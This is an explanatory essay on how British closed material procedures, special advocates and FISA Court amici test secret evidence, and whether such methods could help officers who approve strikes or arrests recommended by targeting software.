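# Special advocates, closed material procedures and FISA amici as models for testing secret evidence before automated force

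## Secret evidence and the person asked to approve force

Governments sometimes act against people using evidence they refuse to show them. A security agency may believe that disclosing a recording or an informer's report would reveal how the agency collected it, or get somebody killed. Several countries have tried to reduce the unfairness by letting an outsider with a security clearance read the evidence and test it in the absent person's place. In the United Kingdom, that outsider is a special advocate, a lawyer who represents the interests of someone the court has excluded from part of the case. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), which rules on secret surveillance applications, can call on a cleared adviser called an amicus.

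Armies and police forces have begun to face a related problem. Software now helps pick targets for strikes, raids and arrests, and the person who must approve each action (the approver) may see very little of what the software's recommendation is based on. Whether the courts' methods could help the approver is an open question that depends a good deal on how well those methods have worked in court.

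In an invented case, targeting software flags a man as a member of an armed group, and a colonel has a few minutes to approve or refuse a strike on him. Her screen shows a name, a location, a high score and the words "corroborated by human source". These are based on two intercepted phone calls, an informer's report and a statistical model that scored the man on his contacts and movements. All of this material is classified. The colonel has a clearance, but she sees none of it because the intercepts belong to one agency, the informer belongs to another, and only the staff of a restricted programme may read the model's rules.

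### What the approver cannot see

The raw intelligence is the recording, photograph or message itself. The colonel gets, at best, a summary of a translation of a call, and mistakes can enter at every stage. A linguist may take a joke literally, or an analyst may tie the phone to a man who sold it last year. Out-of-date information also does damage. In February 2026 a missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says the strike was allegedly American and allegedly relied on out-of-date data; an algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Much of this remains in dispute, and legal scholars cited in *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, point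 out that the United States has not acknowledged the strike. If the allegation is right, the date of the underlying data would have been more useful to an approver than any score.

The reliability of the source is a separate matter, because an accurate transcript can record a lie. Agencies usually reduce an informer's record to a grade. In the scheme common among NATO forces, a letter from A to F rates the source and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information. The grade is useful, but it gives someone's conclusion without the facts behind it. The colonel cannot learn from it that the agency pays the informer for each name he gives, that his family has a land dispute with the target, or that both agencies are paying the same man.

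The officer may also not know how the model works, including which data it takes in, how much weight it gives each item and how often its result is wrong. The best-known example of such a model is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza to score residents on their likely membership of armed groups. *Când ajunge inteligența artificială să decidă cine moare*, an analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites Human Rights Watch as saying that social ties or frequent changes of phone could raise a person's score. Israel denies accusations that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, in part through Lavender, according to War on the Rocks. An officer who knew about the phone rule could immediately object that people in a war zone lose, sell and share phones for all sorts of reasons, but the score alone would give no grounds for that objection.

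A calculation with made-up figures shows how much these hidden details matter. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 people in a district are fighters, and that the model flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 475 fighters and 995 civilians, so the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is only about 32%. If a report like the informer's is independent of the model and ten times as likely to name a given fighter as a given civilian, it raises the odds from 475:995 to 4,750:995, a probability of about 83%. But if the model had already counted the informer's report, the colonel's screen would show the same "corroborated by human source", even though the report added nothing and the probability was still 32%.

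Commanders have always worked from summaries, and nobody could run a war otherwise. But a colonel with a human staff can at least send for the analyst and ask how he knows. That takes time, and critics at a hearing in Washington feared that this time is disappearing (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some targeting experts hope instead that more software will catch more errors. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story of June 2026, gives the example of an automated check against public maps, which would pass anomalies to a person for review. That hope is reasonable when the target is a building, but the check would help less with the man in the colonel's case, because no public map shows whether an informer is honest.

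### What current rules require

American policy requires less than the phrase "human approval" suggests. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 rule on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build each system so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously; the rule does not require a "human in the loop", a person who initiates each action. American policy also does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", although the targeting doctrine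 that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 leaves room for future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive, and it is unclear whether a new version has appeared. The British Ministry of Defence wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Police in England and Wales work under a more general rule in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which requires a constable who arrests a suspect without a warrant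 to have reasonable grounds for the suspicion, whether or not software supplied the name.

None of these formulas specifies how much of the evidence an approver must read. The American directive may not even apply to the colonel's case, because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that only puts a name on a screen looks very much like one of those. The law of war is more demanding on paper. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the United Kingdom, obliges those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. If the approver cannot see the file, what this duty requires depends largely on what counts as "feasible".

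British judges considered a police version of this problem in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). A constable in Northern Ireland had arrested a man after a superior's briefing connected the man with a murder. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the arrest although there was little evidence about the briefing. The constable had to suspect the man himself, so an order without reasons would not have been enough, but he did not have to check what he had been told. A score that comes without reasons is arguably closer to such an order than to the briefing.

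### How courts handle evidence that one side may not read

In an ordinary adversarial hearing, each side sees the other's evidence and challenges it before a neutral judge. Only one side is present at an *ex parte* hearing. Police usually apply for search warrants this way because a suspect with advance notice would remove the evidence. Since nobody is there to answer, the applicant is legally expected to disclose the weaknesses in its own case, and the judge relies heavily on that disclosure. The colonel's decision is also *ex parte*, since the colonel hears from only one side.

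Tomkins (2014), in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, describes how the British government, on the advice of its intelligence services, divides its evidence into open and closed material. The government serves the open material on the other side as usual, but gives the closed material only to the special advocate and, where appropriate, the court. The excluded party and that party's ordinary lawyer, called the open representative, never see the closed material. When the judge relies on it, the court is using a closed material procedure (CMP).

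Everyone who reads closed material, apart from the judge, needs a security clearance. A clearance is the state's judgement, after background checks, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular file, the holder also needs a reason that the agency accepts, known as a "need to know". This is why the colonel can be cleared and still not be allowed to see the closed material.

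Public interest immunity (PII) is an older and quite different way of protecting secrets. Tomkins traces its modern form to *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942). After a submarine sank during trials, killing 99 people, their families sued the builders, and the Admiralty certified that disclosing the plans would harm the public interest. The House of Lords held that judges could not look behind such a certificate. It reversed itself in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), and judges can now read the document in private and weigh the harm of disclosing it against the harm of withholding it. Today a minister or police force must ask whether the material is relevant, whether disclosure carries a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest, and whether that harm outweighs the case for disclosure. The court then decides for itself, and it may choose a partial measure such as redaction. The government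 appears to keep no central record of ministers' claims, so it is unknown how often they make them.

If a PII claim succeeds, the document drops out of the case and neither side can use it. The submarine families had to sue without the plans, and they lost. A government that keeps a document secret this way can't rely on it either. Under a CMP it can, because the document stays in the case and the judge may base the decision on it. CMPs also involve less balancing of secrecy against fairness. Tomkins points out that in the immigration and counter-terrorism cases where Britain first used them, neither the government nor the court balanced the two. Sensitive material stayed closed unless the special advocate could persuade the court otherwise.

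British agencies also have a policy of "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND), under which they refuse to say whether a secret fact is true. The reasoning is sound, within limits. If an agency issued a denial whenever a man was not its informer, its silence about a real informer would expose him, so it has to give the same non-answer every time. The agency therefore won't confirm even an excluded party's correct guess about who accused him. However, the Court of Appeal said in *Mohamed and CF v Home Secretary* (2014) that NCND is not a legal principle.

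### Reading, arguing and stopping

The term "oversight" often covers three powers that different people may hold: reading the evidence, arguing about it to the person who decides, and vetoing the action. Someone arguing about the evidence might point out that a translation is doubtful or that a report is missing from the file. The power to read the evidence or argue about it does not include a veto.

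A special advocate can read the secret evidence and argue against it, but cannot stop a deportation if the judge is not persuaded. The colonel can stop the strike, but she has not read the file, and nobody around her has the job of arguing against it. An inspector who opens the file a year later can read everything, but by then it is too late to stop the strike. A promise that "a cleared person will review the evidence" therefore means little until we know what that person may do after reading it.

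### Where the cleared outsiders came from

The British special advocate system grew out of the case of Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom the Home Secretary detained in 1990 to deport him to India on national security grounds. Chahal had no ordinary right of appeal, so a panel of three advisers reviewed the evidence instead. He could not have a lawyer before the panel and received only an outline of the allegations. The panel's advice was secret, and the Home Secretary was free to ignore it. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the panel was not a court and that Chahal had no proper means of challenging his detention. The court accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but it pointed to Canada's approach. Human rights groups had told the judges that a security-cleared lawyer there could cross-examine witnesses on behalf of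 the absent person.

Parliament responded with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997, which set up a tribunal, known as SIAC, to hear appeals against deportation and similar decisions that ministers take on national security grounds. Unlike the three advisers, SIAC can allow an appeal. The Act also created the special advocate, who represents the appellant's interests in the closed hearings but, unlike an ordinary lawyer, is not "responsible to" the appellant. By 2010, Tomkins reports, a parliamentary committee had counted 21 contexts in which British law allowed special advocates, who had been used in 14 of them. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then made CMPs available in civil litigation generally.

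The American reform came later, prompted by a leak. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency. One of the first was a FISA Court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls every day. The court had approved the collection of such records after hearing only from the government, and nobody represented the millions of people whose calls the order covered. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended that bulk collection programme and required the court's presiding judges to draw up a list of people who could serve as amici.

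## How a closed material procedure runs

Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act 2013 in response to a case that the government had lost. Former detainees had sued MI5, MI6 and other arms of the British state for compensation, alleging complicity in their detention, transfer between countries and mistreatment by foreign authorities at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. The government wanted to defend itself with intelligence that the claimants would never see. In *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not allow this in an ordinary damages claim when no statute provided for it. According to the summary in New Law Journal's *Civil procedure* (2011), the issue was so fundamental that only Parliament should bring closed procedures into ordinary civil cases, including judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public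 body acted lawfully.

Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, considered PII fairer because it treats both sides alike. Supporters of closed procedures reply that a judge will decide better after reading all the evidence than after reading only part of it. Lord Kerr rejected that assumption because "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead". His warning also applies to the words "corroborated by human source" on the colonel's screen.

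The law blog ObiterJ (2011) noted that the case had already settled, so the ruling made no difference to the claimants. Ministers used such settlements to argue for a new law. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, sets out their case in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), his review of the Act's first five years. They argued that when PII excluded documents the government needed for its defence, it had to either pay people whose claims might be false, possibly funding terrorism, or ask the court to strike out the claim, which could deny a hearing to a claimant with a good case. Either way, nobody found out whether the allegations were true. In January 2013 the government estimated that 20 damages claims before the courts depended on national security information, and that three others had settled in the past year.

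In two reports in 2012, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, argued that the government had not produced evidence of a real problem. It said judges already had ways to try sensitive cases, such as combining public interest immunity with redaction or disclosing documents only to a small group of lawyers. If Parliament was going to allow closed material procedures, the committee wanted them to be a last resort, available only after a judge had weighed secrecy against fairness. Parliament gave judges discretion to refuse a closed material procedure but did not make it a last resort.

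Much of this disagreement was about whether to compare a CMP with a case that no court could try, as ministers did, or with an ordinary trial that had some extra protections, as the committee did. Ouseley sides with the ministers on that point. He found that courts using PII had released national security material extremely rarely, if ever, so a claimant who avoided a CMP would probably not have seen the documents anyway.

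### Getting a declaration

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a man because of a tip from MI5 and release him without charge a month later. He then sues them for wrongful arrest. The tip came from an informer whom MI5 will not identify. In ordinary litigation, the police would have to show the man's lawyers every relevant document, including the records of the tip.

Under section 6 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, a minister can ask the court to declare that a party may apply to withhold material in the case, even though the man is suing only the police. Any party can also ask for the declaration, and the court can make it on its own initiative. The procedure is available only in civil cases in the High Court, the courts above it and Scotland's Court of Session. The minister must first have considered claiming public interest immunity (PII), but this requirement is not demanding.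 In *CF v Security Service and others; Mohamed v Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (WLR Daily, 2013), the High Court held that a judge may make the declaration before anyone has claimed PII or a court has ruled on a claim.

Two conditions then apply:

1. A party would have to disclose "sensitive material", which the Act defines as material whose disclosure would damage national security. The condition is also met if the only obstacle to disclosure is a possible PII claim or the legal ban on using intercepted communications in court.
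2. A declaration is in the interests of the "fair and effective administration of justice in the proceedings".

The first condition is narrower than PII, which can also protect diplomatic relations or the economy. Judges have rejected the argument that a secret hearing is never fair and so can never meet the second condition, because accepting it would defeat the purpose of the Act.

The minister does not have to produce the whole secret file at this stage and can choose which documents to rely on. The special advocates told Ouseley that the selection ought to be representative. He disagreed, because the chosen documents had been enough to justify every declaration and the rest of the file would be disclosed later. Some judges have gone further than the Act requires and ordered the government to serve a draft of its closed defence, to see what the parties disagreed about. That seems sensible,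 since it is hard to judge whether a document matters before knowing what the government will use it to prove.

The judge and the special advocate read the selected documents and the minister's full reasons. The man and his open representative know about the application and can argue against it in the open part of the hearing, but without seeing the documents. The special advocate can talk to them freely until the closed material arrives, but needs permission after that.

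Even when both conditions are met, the judge may refuse the declaration. Ouseley found no case in which a judge had done so. The few applications that failed did so because the government had not shown that it needed a CMP. One was in *Logan*, a wrongful arrest claim from Northern Ireland, where the application rested on a misunderstanding about whose knowledge mattered. Under the rule in *O'Hara*, an arrest depends on what the arresting officer personally suspected, so secret intelligence unknown to the officer presumably could not justify it. The same difficulty would arise if police arrested someone on a software recommendation and later defended the arrest with a file that the officer had never seen.

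The Explanatory Notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* call the declaration an "in principle" decision. It allows the government to ask for secrecy but does not yet make any document secret. Section 7 requires the judge to keep the declaration under review and to revoke it if a CMP is no longer in the interests of justice.

### Deciding what stays secret

Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules and section 8 set out the detailed procedure. The government must give the judge and the special advocate all the relevant closed material and its reasons for withholding it from the man. The special advocate lists the passages that he or she thinks the man could safely see. The government responds to each point, and the two sides settle many of them by negotiation. They list the remaining disputes in a schedule, and the judge rules on them one at a time at a hearing that the man and his lawyers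 cannot attend.

The result may be a redacted page, a reworded sentence or a gist. The special advocate and the government can also agree on a question for the man that points him towards an issue without revealing why it matters. For example, they might ask where he was in the last week of March without telling him that an informer had said he was at a meeting. In at least one case under the Act, the government blacked out passages even in the special advocate's copy, saying they were irrelevant. Ouseley says it is the judge's job to check such redactions.

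The judge must let the government withhold a document if disclosing it would damage national security, and does not weigh that damage against fairness as in a public interest immunity claim. The judge must also consider ordering a gist of the document, but the gist cannot contain anything that would damage national security. However, the Act cannot require a court to breach the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In some kinds of case, that right entitles the excluded party to a gist even if disclosing it would damage national security.

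When a judge refuses permission to withhold a document, or orders a gist, the government still does not have to hand anything over. Suppose that MI5's file on the man contains a note saying that the informer had lied before, and that the judge orders a gist of it. If the government refuses to provide the gist, the judge can stop it from relying on the informer or require it to concede that he was unreliable. The note stays secret, but the government can't win the case by hiding it. The rule is well designed but largely untested. The government told Ouseley that it had never held material back after a judge refused permission.

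After this exercise, section 7 requires a formal review of the declaration. The judge must now consider everything the parties have put before the court, not only the documents the minister originally selected. In theory this corrects for a misleading initial selection, but no judge had revoked a declaration by the time Ouseley reported. He suggests that the prospect of a review may have made both sides behave better during disclosure, which is possible but hard to check.

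### The closed hearing and the two judgments

A trial under the Act has an open part, which everyone can attend, and a closed part. When the court turns to the closed material, the man, his open representative and the public leave, and the special advocate stays to question witnesses and argue on his behalf. The judge may accept evidence that the normal rules would exclude.

The secrecy also affects the open part of the proceedings. Ouseley found no sign in the open judgments that any claimant had given oral evidence. A claimant who testified would face questions without knowing what the closed file contained, and might contradict a document that he could easily have explained. The claimant's own barrister also has difficulty questioning the government's witnesses, who may be unable to answer in public.

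At the end of the case, the judge writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one for reasons that cannot safely be published. The excluded party might therefore learn that he has lost but never learn the main reason. The government sees the open judgment first and has five days to request changes on national security grounds. The special advocate can suggest moving passages from the closed judgment to the open one, but the rules provide no equivalent procedure for this.

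| Stage | What the judge and special advocate see | What the excluded party and open representative see |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6 application | The documents selected by the applicant, with full reasons | The open part of the application and hearing |
| Section 8 decisions | All the relevant closed material, apart from any passages redacted for the special advocate | Open material and any passages or gists released to them |
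| Section 7 formal review | Everything put before the court so far | The open arguments and the outcome |
| Closed hearing | The closed evidence and witnesses | Notice of the date, time and place |
| Judgment | The open and closed judgments | The open judgment |

### How often courts use the procedure

The numbers are small. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) gives these totals for the year from 25 June 2024 to 24 June 2025:

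| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications for a declaration | 13 |
| Declarations | 16 |
| Applications to revoke a declaration | 0 |
| Revocations | 0 |
| Judgments on whether to allow a CMP | 3 closed, 3 open |
| Final judgments on the substance of a case | 5 closed, 6 open |

Declarations outnumbered applications because seven of the declarations were for applications made in earlier years. Ouseley counted 54 applications in the first five years: 35 in England and Wales, 19 in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland.

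All 13 applications in the latest year came from ministers. The official count lists one under "persons other than the Secretary of State", but that person was the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who is also a minister. Claimants can benefit from a CMP too. In 2021 a solicitor for two plaintiffs suing over alleged loyalist weapons shipments to Northern Ireland applied for a declaration and got it the same day. Campaigners against arms exports to Saudi Arabia also won a Court of Appeal case that relied on closed material.

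The subject of the cases has also changed. Ministers had justified the Act largely by citing claims like *Al Rawi*. In the period Ouseley reviewed, 16 of the 17 English damages claims concerned alleged British actions abroad. In 2024–25, 11 of the 13 applications arose from disputes about relocating people from Afghanistan.

Some cases take many years. Simone Higgins and Anthony Lee sued the police in Northern Ireland after officers arrested them over offences linked to incendiary devices. The police applied for a declaration in January 2016 and received it that October. They asked to withhold material in June 2017, and the court decided that request four years later. The judge dismissed both claims in 2025, more than nine years after the first application. Other cases move much faster, and one of the Afghan claims went from application to declaration in six days. But both the government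 and the special advocates told Ouseley that a CMP makes litigation considerably slower. The special advocates think the government has no incentive to hurry, and the government complains that they make excessive requests.

### What the Ouseley review found

The Act required an independent review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018. The government did not appoint Ouseley until February 2021. He asked for evidence between April and June 2021, put further questions to the government and the special advocates, compiled a list of cases and examined both open and closed judgments. The ministry published his report in November 2022. His terms of reference covered how the Act had worked, but not whether Parliament should have passed it.

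He concluded that, overall, the Act was meeting its aims. He thought that in almost every case with a declaration, the claim would have collapsed without one or the government would have had to settle without presenting its defence. He found no case in which a judge had granted a declaration over trivial material, and no evidence that the government had used "national security" as a pretext to hide merely embarrassing material. He was much more critical of the training, staff and facilities available to special advocates.

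The review deserves considerable weight because very few people outside government have read closed judgments across so many cases. But none of the claimants' open lawyers in England and Wales responded to the call for evidence, and Ouseley sometimes treated their silence as a sign that a problem was not serious. Where a declaration had no published judgment, he inferred that most of the applications had been uncontested and that the secret material must therefore have been important. He also took the high success rate of applications as evidence that the government brought good cases, but the figures alone cannot show whether the cases were good or the conditions are easy to meet.

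### Why the damages claims settled

Ministers had promised that the Act would let courts decide serious allegations instead of leaving the government to pay to settle them. In the cases Ouseley listed, the government had not defended any damages claim to trial. He says that all but one of these claims settled, but also mentions two that judges struck out because the claimants had not complied with court directions. The Higgins and Lee claims later ended with a judgment for the police, but the annual report does not make clear whether there was a full trial.

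The parties usually settled after the section 8 process had finished but before the government had to release anything that the process might have required it to disclose.

According to Ouseley, the special advocates argue that the Act has failed by its own standard, because it was meant to let the government fight claims and the government is still settling them. He calls this "a significant over-simplification", since most civil claims settle and under the Act the government at least knows which evidence it could use at trial. He thinks it "highly likely" that the settlements rested on a sounder basis than they would have without a CMP. But he also says that the terms are confidential and nobody can know how the Act affected them, so "highly likely" seems too confident.

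The special advocates' conclusion also goes too far, since a government that has seen all the evidence may settle because the claim is good. But by the end of the section 8 process the government also knows what it may have to reveal, and it might settle to avoid revealing it. Ouseley accepts that this could happen where a judge refuses permission to withhold damaging material. Such settlements might also help to explain why the government has never had to defy a refusal, because they end the case first.

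The claimant has to decide whether to accept a settlement offer without knowing how strong the closed case is. The special advocate does know, but special advocates told Ouseley that they generally played no part in settlements. They also said the government routinely objected when they asked to attend mediation, a negotiation led by a neutral third party. Ouseley thought this potentially unfair. He recommended that special advocates be allowed to attend if the open representatives wanted them to, and to tell the government's lawyers in private if those lawyers were misrepresenting the closed evidence.

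The UK government refused in *Closed material procedure* (2024), its reply to the review. It said that mediation generally dealt only with open matters, because its policy of neither confirming nor denying secret facts prevented it from discussing the rest. It also argued that mediations usually took place in insecure buildings, where a special advocate might accidentally reveal something secret, and that extra rules would make settlement harder. The security concern is reasonable, although Ouseley had heard of no accidental disclosure by a special advocate and had suggested that special advocates could speak only to the government's own lawyers. But the point about open matters doesn't answer his main objection, because even if nobody mentions the closed evidence, the government has read it and can set its offer accordingly, while the claimant has to guess. The government promised to keep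 the matter under review. The Ministry of Justice's current court rules include some of the other changes Ouseley wanted, but their list of a special advocate's functions does not mention mediation.

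## What a special advocate can do after reading the evidence

Once the closed material arrives, a special advocate's job is to argue that the excluded party should see more of it, and to test whatever stays closed by questioning the government's witnesses and disputing what the evidence proves. In *Al-Libi v Home Office*, Chamberlain (2026) calls special advocates the principal means of reducing the unfairness of a closed material procedure. Before he became a High Court judge, he was a special advocate himself, and he wrote one of the clearest criticisms of the role.

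### Getting more evidence into the open

The judge is not allowed to weigh national security against fairness, so an advocate gains little by showing how badly the excluded party needs a document. It is more useful to argue that releasing it would not damage national security. For example, the advocate might show that a newspaper has already printed the fact, or that the government could summarise a conversation without the detail that identifies the informer.

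Special advocates can get uneven results even within one case. A former senior officer, known as Witness IIA126, is challenging decisions that exclude him and his lawyers from the most secret hearings of a public inquiry into whether British forces killed people unlawfully in Afghanistan. A group called the Afghan Families has its own special advocates in his case. Farbey (2026), in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, records that the families' advocates settled their disclosure points with the inquiry's chair by negotiation. This produced gists of some closed material, which the officer can also use. His own advocates asked for more documents to be made open, and for others that they had not yet seen. Farbey looked for further passages that could safely be disclosed, but held that the rest had to stay secret from him.

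The officer had also proposed a confidentiality ring as an alternative to special advocates. He or named lawyers on his team would have read the closed material and attended the closed hearings under conditions set by the court. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* reports that Farbey refused. A ring would have let people who knew the facts discuss the evidence with each other, but it would also have disclosed the secrets to some of the people the chair wanted to keep them from.

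A special advocate can dispute where the government searches for evidence, as well as what it redacts. Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States has held at Guantánamo Bay for nearly 20 years, is suing over claims that MI5 and MI6 supplied questions for his interrogators while the CIA was torturing him. In 2025 his open lawyers called the government's plan for searching its records too narrow, but they could not know what a wider search would find. Rachel Toney, one of his special advocates, had a much better idea of what it would find, because she had worked on a similar claim by another detainee, Abu Zubaydah, and still had the closed files and her notes. The special advocates argued that the government should use the searches in earlier cases as the starting point for this one. After a closed hearing in December 2025, Chamberlain ruled in Toney's favour on the scope of disclosure.

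That success came from comparing two secret files, which neither claimant could have done. Other advocates have used knowledge from one case to show that the government had breached its duties of disclosure or candour in another. But Chamberlain has since said that an advocate who wants to use closed documents from an earlier case needs permission from the court or from whoever supplied them. He relied on the old principle that a lawyer who receives an opponent's documents may use them only in the case for which they were supplied. An advocate who cannot use what they learned from one file when reading the next will find it harder to notice that the same informer has been wrong before.

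### Testing what stays closed

Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets special advocates argue, cross-examine witnesses and present their own evidence in closed hearings. Formally, they can do most of what an ordinary barrister can do at a trial.

Cross-examination works best on an eyewitness, but the witness in a closed hearing is often an official who has read the reports and speaks for the agency. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) reports that almost all the practising special advocates signed a joint response to the government's plans for the 2013 Act, complaining that courts were accepting second- or third-hand hearsay from sources whom nobody could question, even in closed session. An advocate can get the official to admit that a report is old or that the source had no direct knowledge, but the official may not know whether the source had a grudge.

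The same response said that advocates could not in practice call evidence, whatever the rules allowed. Most people who could support the excluded party's account have no clearance, and the advocate cannot tell them what they would need to prove. Finding a technical expert is also difficult, because the advocate needs someone with the right skill and a clearance who does not depend on the agency. A linguist who disagreed with the agency's translation of a phone call might help more than a day of cross-examination. So might a statistician, if the evidence included a score from a targeting model. Without one, a lawyer can ask how the model works but will struggle to judge the answer.

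It is hard to say how often advocates use these powers, because the hearings are secret and the Ministry of Justice's annual figures cover applications and judgments but not witnesses. Nearly all the damages claims that Ouseley examined settled before trial, so the advocates in those cases must have had little chance to question anyone about the substance of the claims.

### The ban on communication

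The advocate can talk freely to the excluded party and the open representative only before seeing the closed material, when the advocate does not yet know what to ask. About the best the advocate can do is collect a general account of the person's life, contacts and movements, and hope it covers the allegations in the file.

After reading the secret evidence, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss anything connected with the proceedings, even matters that are not secret. The excluded party can still write to the advocate through the open representative, but the advocate can only acknowledge receipt.

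An advocate who wants to ask something must submit the proposed message to the court. The court tells the government what the message says, the government can object, and the judge decides. The advocate can also try to agree the wording with the government beforehand. Either way, the opposing side sees the question. If the question is about a particular week in March, the government's lawyers learn which part of their evidence worries the advocate, so an advocate may decide that the answer is not worth revealing that concern.

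Legal privilege normally stops one side from reading the other side's discussions with its lawyers. A confidential channel is meant to preserve this protection for a special advocate's privileged messages. Officials outside the government's litigation team check the messages for secrets, so the opposing lawyers do not read them. This protects the advocate's tactics, but the advocate still cannot ask the most useful questions, because the officials have to stop any question that would reveal what is in the file.

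Advocates who have read the secret evidence could reveal it by accident, which is a decent reason for banning them from then communicating with the excluded party. An advocate who has read the file will find it difficult to ask about a particular afternoon without showing that it matters. If only three people knew about a meeting, a question about it could be enough to expose the informer.

In an extreme case in 2025, special advocates argued an appeal arising from a leak of data about Afghans with no help from the appellants or their open lawyers, who did not know the appeal was taking place, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing the Afghan data leak* (2025). The Court of Appeal gave its decision in July and published an open version in October.

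### What the ban hides

Chamberlain explained the problem in a 2012 newspaper article, while still a special advocate. Suppose the state alleges that his client met a terrorist at a particular time. The advocate cannot ask the client whether he was there, or why. If the client has an alibi or an innocent explanation, neither the advocate nor the court will hear it. Lord Bingham, a senior judge, had compared the job to "taking blind shots at a hidden target".

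Suppose the closed file says that the man met a bomb-maker in a Birmingham café at three o'clock on 12 March. An informer reported the meeting, and the man's phone connected to a nearby mast. The advocate can ask whether the mast data places the phone in the café or only within half a mile of it, whether the informer had ever seen the man before, and whether another report put the bomb-maker in Leeds that afternoon. A careful lawyer can find mistakes like these without talking to the client, because the evidence of them is in the agency's own records.

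Now suppose that the records all agree and the allegation is still wrong:

- The man was at a hospital with his daughter, and the ward kept a record of the visit.
- His brother had borrowed the phone.
- He was in the café, but he knew the bomb-maker only as his landlord and was paying the rent.
- The informer owed him money and wanted him out of the way.

The man could explain any of these in a minute if he knew the allegation. The agency might have acted honestly and still have no record of them. The advocate can tell the judge that an innocent explanation may exist, but this is true of almost any allegation and won't carry much weight.

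An agreed question about that whole week might bring out the hospital visit. It would be less likely to bring out the landlord, because people do not usually think they need to explain paying the rent. The ban therefore does most harm when the file is consistent and the missing fact is ordinary. For example, one possible error in the colonel's case involves a phone that a man sold last year. Every later record could point to the wrong man, and someone who read the entire file might end up more confident than before.

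### The right to a gist

A gist can repair some of this damage, because it lets the excluded party supply facts that the agency doesn't have. In *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights set out when a person must receive one. Britain had detained foreign nationals without charge as suspected terrorists, and they challenged their detention before SIAC with the help of special advocates. The court accepted that an advocate could make up for a good deal of secrecy, but not if the detainee knew too little to give useful instructions. Some of the men had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named people at stated times and places, and could answer them. Another man could see evidence that large sums had passed through his bank account, but not the evidence that supposedly connected the money with terrorism. The court held that he could not effectively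 challenge that allegation.

A few months later the House of Lords applied this reasoning to control orders, which subjected terrorist suspects to curfews and limits on whom they could meet. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), it held that the suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the special advocate. He need not see the evidence or know where it came from. The government must disclose this much, even if doing so would damage national security, or stop relying on the allegation. The government later revoked AF's order instead of making the disclosure.

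The government had argued that a hearing could be fair without a gist if nothing the suspect said could make a difference. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, doubted that judges could often be confident of that. His doubt applies to the café example, where the closed case looks conclusive until somebody mentions the landlord. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European decision bound him. He thought that decision was wrong and could destroy the control order system.

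The UK Supreme Court limited the right in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011). Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after the police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued for discrimination, and the Home Office defended itself with closed material. The court held that he had no automatic right to a gist, because he was seeking compensation in a claim he had brought himself and his liberty was not at stake. A right to a gist might have forced the Home Office to choose between revealing secrets and paying a claim it could have defeated. Lord Kerr, the only dissenter, thought that the right to know the case against you should not depend on the kind of case.

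A gist also has to arrive in time. An information tribunal gave one appellant a gist of the closed material only after dismissing his appeal. In May 2026 an appeal judge held that this was a procedural irregularity because it left him no meaningful chance to respond (Butler (2026), in *Mr Peter Wilson v The Information Commissioner*).

### C3 and Ansari

Two High Court rulings in 2026 show that the right to a gist depends only partly on how much the excluded party stands to lose, although *Tariq* seemed to tie the right to those stakes.

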